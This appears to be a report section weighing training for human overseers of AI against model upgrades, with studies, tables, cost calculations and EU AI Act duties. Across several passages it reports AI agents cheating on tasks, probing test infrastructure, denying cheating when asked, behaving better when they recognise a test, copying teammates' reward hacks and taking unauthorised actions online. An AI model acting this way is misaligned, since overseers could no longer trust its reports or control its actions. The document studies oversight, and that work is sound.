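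Better instructions cost less than a new model or a training course. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With ordinary instructions, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. Instructions that listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure cut this to 8.5%. Cheating rose in four models, but that could be chance because each model tried each task only once per set of instructions. Some agents also switched from web searches to probing the test infrastructure.

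### Why a good test score may not last

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. Clues might include an invented company, unusually tidy files or a suspiciously convenient chance to cheat. Suppose a model cheats in 8% of tasks when it believes they are real and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, its measured rate is 0.8%. Switching to it from a model that cheats in 62.8% of tasks would appear to cut cheating almost eightyfold but would actually cut it about eightfold.

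That would still be a large improvement, and Gray Swan's published results don't show that the best models did this. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, but a model can recognise a test it has never seen. Companies can guard against this by checking a random sample of an agent's real work, which requires overseers who can tell when it has cheated.

Cheating rates also depend heavily on the task. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most denied it when asked. Overseers therefore can't rely on asking an agent what it did. Stokel-Walker's August article, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, describes a British evaluation in which agents from those two companies,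 which lead Gray Swan's ranking, took unauthorised actions online. Both reports predate the newest models.

Agents that work in teams may behave worse than tests of single agents suggest. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see each other's submissions. Agents rarely cheated when alone, but 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted cheated too. Among agents that saw an AI reviewer reject the cheat, 34% still cheated. An overseer who catches a cheat should therefore remove it from the shared record before other agents see it.

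### Training a model to convince people

Developers often train language models on human ratings of their answers, which makes the models more likely to produce answers that people rate highly. If the raters can't tell a correct answer from a persuasive wrong one, a model can improve its ratings without becoming more accurate.

In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models in the usual way on questions about long texts and on programming problems, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. The training did not make the answers more accurate, but it raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 points for the programs. In the residual-harm formula, the model error rate stayed about the same while the catch rate fell.

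InternetUA reports that in an August 2026 study by Anthropic, models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which tired overseers approve bad work and developers then train the next model on those approvals.

As with the blood-cell labels, better human judgements also improve the next model, but a company that rents its AI gets this benefit only if its corrections reach the developer. Wen's evaluators had limited time, so longer reviews or a way to run the program might help raters more than a training course.

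### AI supervisors

An AI supervisor can read every step of an agent's work without getting bored. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured how much damage such supervisors prevent. The agents issued refunds, handled product recalls and recorded damaged stock in the simulated back office of an online shop. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor saw the work so far and could allow the action or replace it, but it could replace only one action per run.

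The researchers then restarted the run from that point five times with the supervisor's action and five times with the agent's original one. The difference in success rates measures the intervention's effect without crediting the supervisor when the agent would have recovered anyway. The test used 62 runs that were heading for failure and 25 that were going to succeed. The last column shows how well the same models did when they saw a whole failed run afterwards and chose one action to change.

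| Supervisor | Gain in success on failing runs, in points | Good runs interrupted | Gain when diagnosing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.5 | 2 of 25 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.5 | 3 of 25 | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.5 | 1 of 25 | 32.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32.9 | 8 of 25 | 37.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.6 | 3 of 25 | 45.2 |

The supervisors stepped in on nearly all the failing runs, so their main difficulty was choosing an action that would fix the problem. GPT-6.1 Sol was good at choosing one after a run had ended, but it was the weakest supervisor during the run. It often stepped in early and made the agent read a document, but the agent could still make the same mistake afterwards. A company that selects human or AI overseers by how well they explain past failures may therefore not get the ones who are best at preventing new failures.

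Gemini 3.8 Flash was one of the two best supervisors here, but it cheated the most in Gray Swan's test. Both results can hold because the supervisors were looking for honest mistakes and had little opportunity to cheat. Together, they show that a model's skill at catching errors doesn't predict how it will behave when it does the work itself.

About 70% of the runs in this test were failing. If only 2% of 1,000 runs were failing, a supervisor with Gemini's rates would intervene correctly in 19 of the 20 failing runs and unnecessarily in about 78 others. In the simulation, unnecessary interventions did no harm on average, but they would take up people's time if each one needed a person's approval. The study had no human supervisors, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better.

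In other settings, false alarms by AI overseers are a serious problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models could use real reviews to check restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements. Some recommendations broke one requirement, and a review showing this was always available. The researchers varied only how much the recommending AI wrote about the steps it had supposedly taken.

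The overseers caught at least 99% of the errors however detailed this account was, even when it included a false statement that the requirement had been checked. But longer accounts made some of them reject more correct work. The most susceptible model's false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%. Labelling each review with the restaurant it described reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Two Claude models were barely affected, and most of the increase in false alarms came from three models that anyone can download.

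In Microsoft's study, by contrast, people often accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable. A company that gives the same record to people and an AI overseer may need to set separate criteria for each. Chen's experiment doesn't show how well AI overseers find errors when the evidence is missing or hidden, a case that is harder and probably more common in real work.

### When training people stops paying

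If an overseer and an AI disagree about a question with two possible answers, one of them is right. The table shows how often the overseer is right, assuming that their mistakes are unrelated and that neither gives any sign of being unsure.

| | Overseer right 70% of the time | Overseer right 80% after training |
|---|---|---|
| AI right 75% of the time | 44% | 57% |
| AI right 95% of the time | 11% | 17% |

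Training makes the overseer's judgment useful with the weaker AI but not with the stronger one, because accepting the stronger AI's answer is still the better choice in every disagreement. Even experts may not stay ahead of AI. King and Worthington reported in October 2026 that AI reviews had outscored those written by experts.

Overseers need to be more accurate than the AI on only some cases, but they have to know which ones. Checking work is also often easier than doing it. Someone who couldn't have written a legal report can still see whether a quoted sentence appears in the source, and someone who couldn't have written a program can still see that it deleted the wrong file. Training in such checks should stay useful longer than training in the subject itself. However, people may check only what is easy to check. Participants in Microsoft's study often confirmed the agent's arithmetic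 and missed an error elsewhere.

Some decisions remain with people however good the AI becomes, because they depend on what somebody wants. Three participants noticed that the Seattle Aquarium's prices vary by day, and each wanted a different calculation, using the average, highest or weekend price. A more capable agent could ask which they preferred, but it couldn't work out the answer from the website. A grader in Faas's workshops made a similar point about accountability: "Somebody should be responsible for the grade".

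People may also notice some kinds of deception that AI misses. In one of Xu's deception tests, people were right 83% of the time and the AI 82%, but they made different mistakes. People were better at noticing manipulation attempts, and the AI was better at noticing technical threats. In another test, of sabotage by agents, the AI was right 58% of the time and people 42%. A company would therefore have to find out which kinds of deception its own staff can recognise.

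Finally, somebody has to check the AI overseers. A company can do this by planting errors for them to find. Its staff don't have to be able to judge every piece of work, as long as they still know it well enough to invent realistic errors.

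## Comparing the cases and dividing a budget

The table compares what each kind of spending achieved in the eight cases. "Measured" means researchers observed the effect, "inferred" means someone calculated or argued it from other results, and "untested" means the research leaves the question open. The effects are on different scales, so a larger number doesn't always mean a larger benefit.

| Case | Training | Selection | Tooling and routing | Better model |
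|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Inferred: perfect use of the AI would cut deviation from the specialists by up to a third | Inferred: more skilled readers would miss less pneumonia | Measured: clinical history cut deviation by 4% | Untested |
| Breast screening | Measured: 3 to 4 points more cancers found in a test, possibly by chance | Inferred: a yearly test could identify weak readers | Measured: AI scores and a new workflow found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings | Measured: flagged 6 points more of the cancers radiologists had found, but no more of those they had missed |
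| Chatbot diagnoses | Untested: every doctor had taken a course | Untested | Measured: an accuracy figure and a warning light added 7.6 points to doctors' scores | Inferred: about 1.4 points if errors fell from 10% to 5% |
| Baggage screening | Measured, but not in a randomised trial: clear improvement with weekly practice | Measured: better scorers on fake threats passed more covert tests | Measured: reliable marking of explosives helped screeners who did poorly without it | Inferred: rarity cancels roughly a quarter of the gain |
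| Fact-checking | Inferred: 2.2 points from perfect weighing of evidence | Inferred: about 2 points from hiring the better half | Measured: quotations without a verdict added 6 points on hard sentences | Measured: 13 points if the AI decides alone |
| Air traffic control | Measured in another field: practice with a failing aid made people check more | Measured: top scorers were 8 points likelier to qualify, but the effect on catches is unknown | Measured in simulation: a conflict aid helped until it missed a conflict | Inferred: corrected collision-avoidance software should help, but accidents are too rare to show it |
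| Red-teaming | Untested | Inferred: a few testers are much more effective than the rest | Untested against people on the same task | Measured: experts took over 7 hours to break the safeguards instead of 10 minutes, though the attacks differed |
| Supervising agents | Untested | Untested | Measured: a clearer display left the catch rate at 54% | Measured: cheating ranged from 0.8% to 62.8% of runs between models |

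The evidence is weakest for training. Training clearly improved what people detect only in baggage screening, while researchers measured the benefit of a better model in four of the eight cases. Researchers didn't measure both on the same task in any of the cases. Fact-checking comes closest, with a measured gain from a better model and a calculated gain from training.

One reason for the imbalance is that models are easier to test than people. Larsen's team could run new breast-screening software on old mammograms, while Geller's had to recruit radiologists, teach them and wait months to retest them. Published results will therefore tend to favour improving the model, even in fields where a good training course would help as much.

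### Conditions that favour overseers

Training is most promising when the catch rate is low because overseers lack practice, and when they can quickly find out whether they were right. Baggage screeners meet both conditions, since the machine can show them a missed knife within seconds. Doctors rarely get such clear feedback from their patients.

Overseers also add more when they know something the AI doesn't. Radiologists could read the referring doctor's notes, which CheXpert couldn't, and only the family knew which day it wanted to visit the aquarium. This advantage may be temporary, so before paying for a training course, an organisation should ask whether giving the AI the same information would cost less.

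The overseer must also be able to recognise errors in time to fix them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The median mistake occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the mistake and the visible failure was two-thirds of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

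An attentive person would therefore have had the evidence and time to notice the failure in many of these runs. But Wang and colleagues used an AI model to annotate the runs and had no human overseers, so they can't show that people would have noticed. Microsoft's participants often accepted wrong answers even when they could see the agent's full record. An AI overseer that looks only for contradictions might be a better purchase than a training course, and Wang and colleagues list independent judges of this kind among the controls that would cover most of the failures.

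Overseers also need a way to correct the problems they notice. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but none of the responses corrected it. Gaube and colleagues say that catching errors depends on how detectable they are, how able the overseer is, and how well the available interventions work. An overseer who can only tell the agent to try again may catch an error without preventing any harm.

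A small number of cases favours overseers because a small team can handle them, and a small team is cheap to train.

Some organisations can't improve their model, because they rent it or because a regulator has approved only one version. They should still check whether they can switch to a different model, because competing AI agents differ greatly in how often they cheat.

### Conditions that favour the model

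High volume favours spending on the model, because each additional case costs little when software handles it and a substantial amount when people do. The need for a fast response also favours the model, as in the last half-minute before a mid-air collision. If an agent can delete a file in a second, an overseer can't stop it in time unless the software holds the deletion until someone approves it.

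Some errors are beyond the overseer's ability to catch. The freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers about law and surgery, for example, lacked the expertise to catch many of the errors. A short course in checking AI answers would not have taught them the law of evidence. An organisation could hire lawyers instead, but it would then have to compare their pay with the price of a better model.

Finally, the catch rate may be near its ceiling, which can be well below 100%. Overseers may not have time to examine every case, and no course could teach a radiologist to find a cancer that doesn't yet show on the mammogram.

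These conditions often conflict. A hospital may have both a huge number of scans and radiologists who know things the AI doesn't. It can apply the conditions to each group of cases separately, then send the routine scans to the AI and spend its training money on the people who read the rest.

### Finding out why overseers miss errors

The conditions suggest which purchases are promising, but an organisation can learn what they achieve there only by measuring. The first step is to measure overseers' catch rate and false-alarm rate by giving them planted errors mixed with outputs known to be correct, with errors about as rare as in ordinary work. The AI's own past mistakes are the best errors to plant, because invented ones may be easier to spot.

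Next, an organisation can find out why overseers missed errors by giving them new errors of the same kind and changing one thing at a time.

| What to change or ask | What the result suggests | What to pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Allow unlimited time | If catches rise, overseers are too rushed | More time, or fewer cases to review |
| Hide the AI's answer until overseers have given their own | If catches rise, the AI's answer is misleading them | A delayed answer, or practice with wrong advice |
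| Point out the relevant evidence | If catches rise, they have trouble finding it | Better displays or AI checks |
| Compare overseers with each other | If some catch far more than others, skill matters | Training or selection |
| Ask in private what they noticed | If they saw errors and let them pass, they lack authority or a reason to act | Clear rules and managers' support |
| Try the best specialists available | If even they miss the errors, people may be unable to catch them | A better model |

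The organisation should then pilot each promising option on a randomly chosen half of its overseers. To test a new model, it can first compare it with the current one on past cases, then give the new model's outputs to a randomly chosen half of the overseers.

A pilot needs about 350 seeded errors in each of its two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 70%, by the usual statistical standard. If one case in 50 contains a seeded error, the pilot takes 35,000 cases, or about four months for an organisation with 100,000 cases a year. It takes longer if overseers differ greatly in skill, because two unusually good people in one group could make it look as though the course had worked.

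Detecting a rise from 60% to 64% would take about 2,300 seeded errors in each group, or more than two years of cases at the same rate. The organisation could seed errors at a higher rate, but people find a larger share of errors when errors are common, so the results would apply less well to ordinary work. Most organisations can therefore identify a course that works very well but can't tell a modest benefit from none.

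The price of each option is

price per prevented error = added cost ÷ reduction in missed errors

The added cost should include overseers' time and any change in the number of false alarms. The organisation buys the cheapest option if it costs less than the harm from a missed error, then recalculates the prices of the others. It measures the catch rate again after every model update.

### A worked example

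All the figures in this example are invented. An organisation has 100,000 cases a year, its AI errs in 2% of them, and its overseers catch 60% of the errors, so 800 errors get through. Training the overseers would cost $100,000 a year and raise the catch rate to 70%. Upgrading the model would cost $400,000 a year and halve the error rate, but the catch rate would fall to 50% because errors would be rarer and less familiar.

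| Purchase | Cost | Wrong outputs | Catch rate | Missed errors | Prevented | Price per prevented error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 2,000 | 60% | 800 | | |
| Training | $100,000 | 2,000 | 70% | 600 | 200 | $500 |
| Upgrade | $400,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 300 | $1,333 |
| Both | $500,000 | 1,000 | 60% | 400 | 400 | $1,250 |

Training costs less per error prevented, but the upgrade prevents more errors. The last row assumes the upgrade lowers trained overseers' catch rate by ten points too.

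The ranking depends on volume. If the organisation needs twice as many overseers for twice as many cases, training costs $1 per case and each prevented error still costs $500. The upgrade costs $400,000 however many cases there are, and it prevents three missed errors per 1,000 cases. The prices are equal at

$400,000 ÷ (0.003 × $500) ≈ 267,000 cases a year

Above that volume, the upgrade is cheaper. If the vendor charges by the case, the upgrade's cost also grows with volume, so volume no longer determines which option is cheaper. The upgrade would then be cheaper only if it added less than $1.50 to the price of a case.

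The result also depends on two uncertain assumptions: how far the catch rate slips after the upgrade, and how much the course achieves.

| Assumption | Training, per prevented error | Upgrade, per prevented error | Upgrade is cheaper above |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | $500 | $1,333 | 267,000 cases |
| Catch rate stays at 60% after the upgrade | $500 | $1,000 | 200,000 cases |
| Catch rate slips to 40% after the upgrade | $500 | $2,000 | 400,000 cases |
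| Training raises the catch rate only to 65% | $1,000 | $1,333 | 133,000 cases |
| Training raises the catch rate only to 63% | $1,667 | $1,333 | 80,000 cases |

With 100,000 cases, training has to raise the catch rate by at least 3.75 points to match the upgrade. The mammography courses raised the share of cancers found by about that much, and the gain may have been due to chance. An organisation that assumes a ten-point gain without running a pilot could easily make the wrong choice. If each seeded error takes half an hour to prepare at $60 an hour, the 700 needed for a pilot cost $21,000, which is reasonable before spending $100,000 every year.

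False alarms can also reverse the ranking. Suppose the overseers wrongly reject 5% of correct outputs at the start, and the course raises their catch rate only by making them more suspicious. By the signal detection formulas, the course would add about 3,400 false alarms a year. If the catch rate slips after the upgrade because overseers demand more evidence before rejecting an output, the upgrade would reduce false alarms by about 2,000 a year. The upgrade is then cheaper if each false alarm costs more than about $35.

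The payment period also matters. If the organisation can buy the upgrade once for $400,000 and keep it, while training costs $100,000 every year, the 267,000 cases can build up over two years and eight months. But by then the model may be out of date, or the vendor may have withdrawn it.

Buying either option makes the other less valuable. Training prevents 200 missed errors with the old model but only 100 with the new one, so its cost per miss prevented doubles to $1,000. The upgrade prevents 300 with untrained overseers but only 200 with trained ones, so its cost per miss prevented rises from $1,333 to $2,000.

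How to divide the budget then depends on the harm from a missed error. Below $500, neither purchase is worthwhile. Between $500 and $2,000, the organisation should buy only the training, and above $2,000 it should buy both. If each missed error costs $1,500, the upgrade may seem worthwhile at its original price of $1,333, but buying it would lose money if the overseers were already trained.

When the budget is fixed, the cheapest option may not be the best. With $400,000, the organisation can't afford both the training and the upgrade. The upgrade prevents 100 more errors than the training but costs $300,000 more, or $3,000 for each additional error. If a missed error costs $5,000, the upgrade is the better choice. But the organisation should first check whether the $300,000 left over after training could buy something else, such as enough time for overseers to examine every case.

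### The legal minimum in the EU

In the European Union, an organisation that uses high-risk AI can't cut its spending on overseers to zero, however good the model. The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the system's supplier and the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias.

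The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to appoint competent, trained and well-supported overseers with the authority to act. The organisation must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to believe that the system poses a risk even when people follow the instructions. It has to keep the system's logs for at least six months, and these would also give it real errors to use as seeds.

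Neither article sets a minimum catch rate. An organisation could train its overseers, formally appoint them and give them a stop button without knowing whether they catch 10% of errors or 90%. The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. It requires at least two qualified people to confirm a match separately before the organisation acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

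The EU AI Act doesn't let organisations use overseers as a substitute for a sound model. Article 14 describes oversight as a protection against risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists data governance, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity among those requirements.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed these duties but left the two articles unchanged. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

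The same regulation weakened a separate duty, already in force, to make sure that staff understand AI. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A general literacy course might satisfy this duty and still leave overseers without the competence that Article 26 will require.

The legal minimum is a fixed cost, so the budget choice between overseers and the model concerns only the money beyond it. If the law already required the organisation in the example to pay for the $100,000 course, the relevant price of the upgrade would be $2,000 per prevented error instead of $1,333.

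Authority is the easiest requirement for organisations to meet on paper and ignore in practice. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes how Ofqual, the English exams regulator, used an algorithm to set grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was used, so training its members would not have changed the grades.

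### Experienced professionals and a biased AI

A large experiment by the European Commission's research centre shows that experience and a warning may achieve little. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) asked 1,411 recruiters and bankers in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. Recruiters earned more if the person they chose had done more sums, and bankers earned more if theirs had repaid more.

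About a third of the professionals chose among the applicants without help. Another third received recommendations from an AI that favoured men and Germans, and the rest from a fair AI that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the biased AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the biased one. They followed even the strongest recommendations only 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Their choices without the AI were no better than random, and the AI did not improve them. Bankers with the biased AI received an average of 110 points back on a loan of 100, but would have received 120 by always following its advice. That gap may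 be exaggerated because, as the paper acknowledges, there was no separate data on which to test the AI.

Even this weak influence changed who got chosen. With the biased AI, participants picked Italians less often, and male participants went from slightly favouring women to favouring men. With the fair AI, the preference by gender disappeared, but German participants still chose fewer Italians. Fixing the model therefore did not remove this remaining discrimination, which came from the overseers.

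Participants who had the biased AI rated it just as fair as other participants rated the fair AI. Those who said they had relied on the AI did not follow its recommendations more often than other participants. A survey after a course may therefore show very little about how overseers behave, so an organisation should measure their behaviour directly, for example with seeded errors.

Interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants showed that they generally put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and that they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A recruiter like this might learn to recognise a biased recommendation and still accept it, believing that the company would prefer the result. In that case, even a very good course would hardly change the catch rate.

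This is a plausible explanation, but the experiment didn't test it. The participants had no employer to please when they made their choices, and 13 volunteers may not be typical. Predicting who will be quick at sums is also an unusual task for a recruiter, so the participants' experience may not have given them the relevant skill. To test the explanation directly, researchers could give one group of overseers a course, another clear rules and their managers' explicit support, and a third both.

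The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. A recruiter who picks one man over one woman can't tell from that choice whether they are biased, but a record of 500 choices might show it. Gaube and colleagues distinguish overseers who correct single outputs from those who look for patterns across many cases and can have the system redesigned or retrained. An organisation worried about discrimination may get more from one analyst who can read the logs and has the authority to act on them than from another training course for every recruiter.
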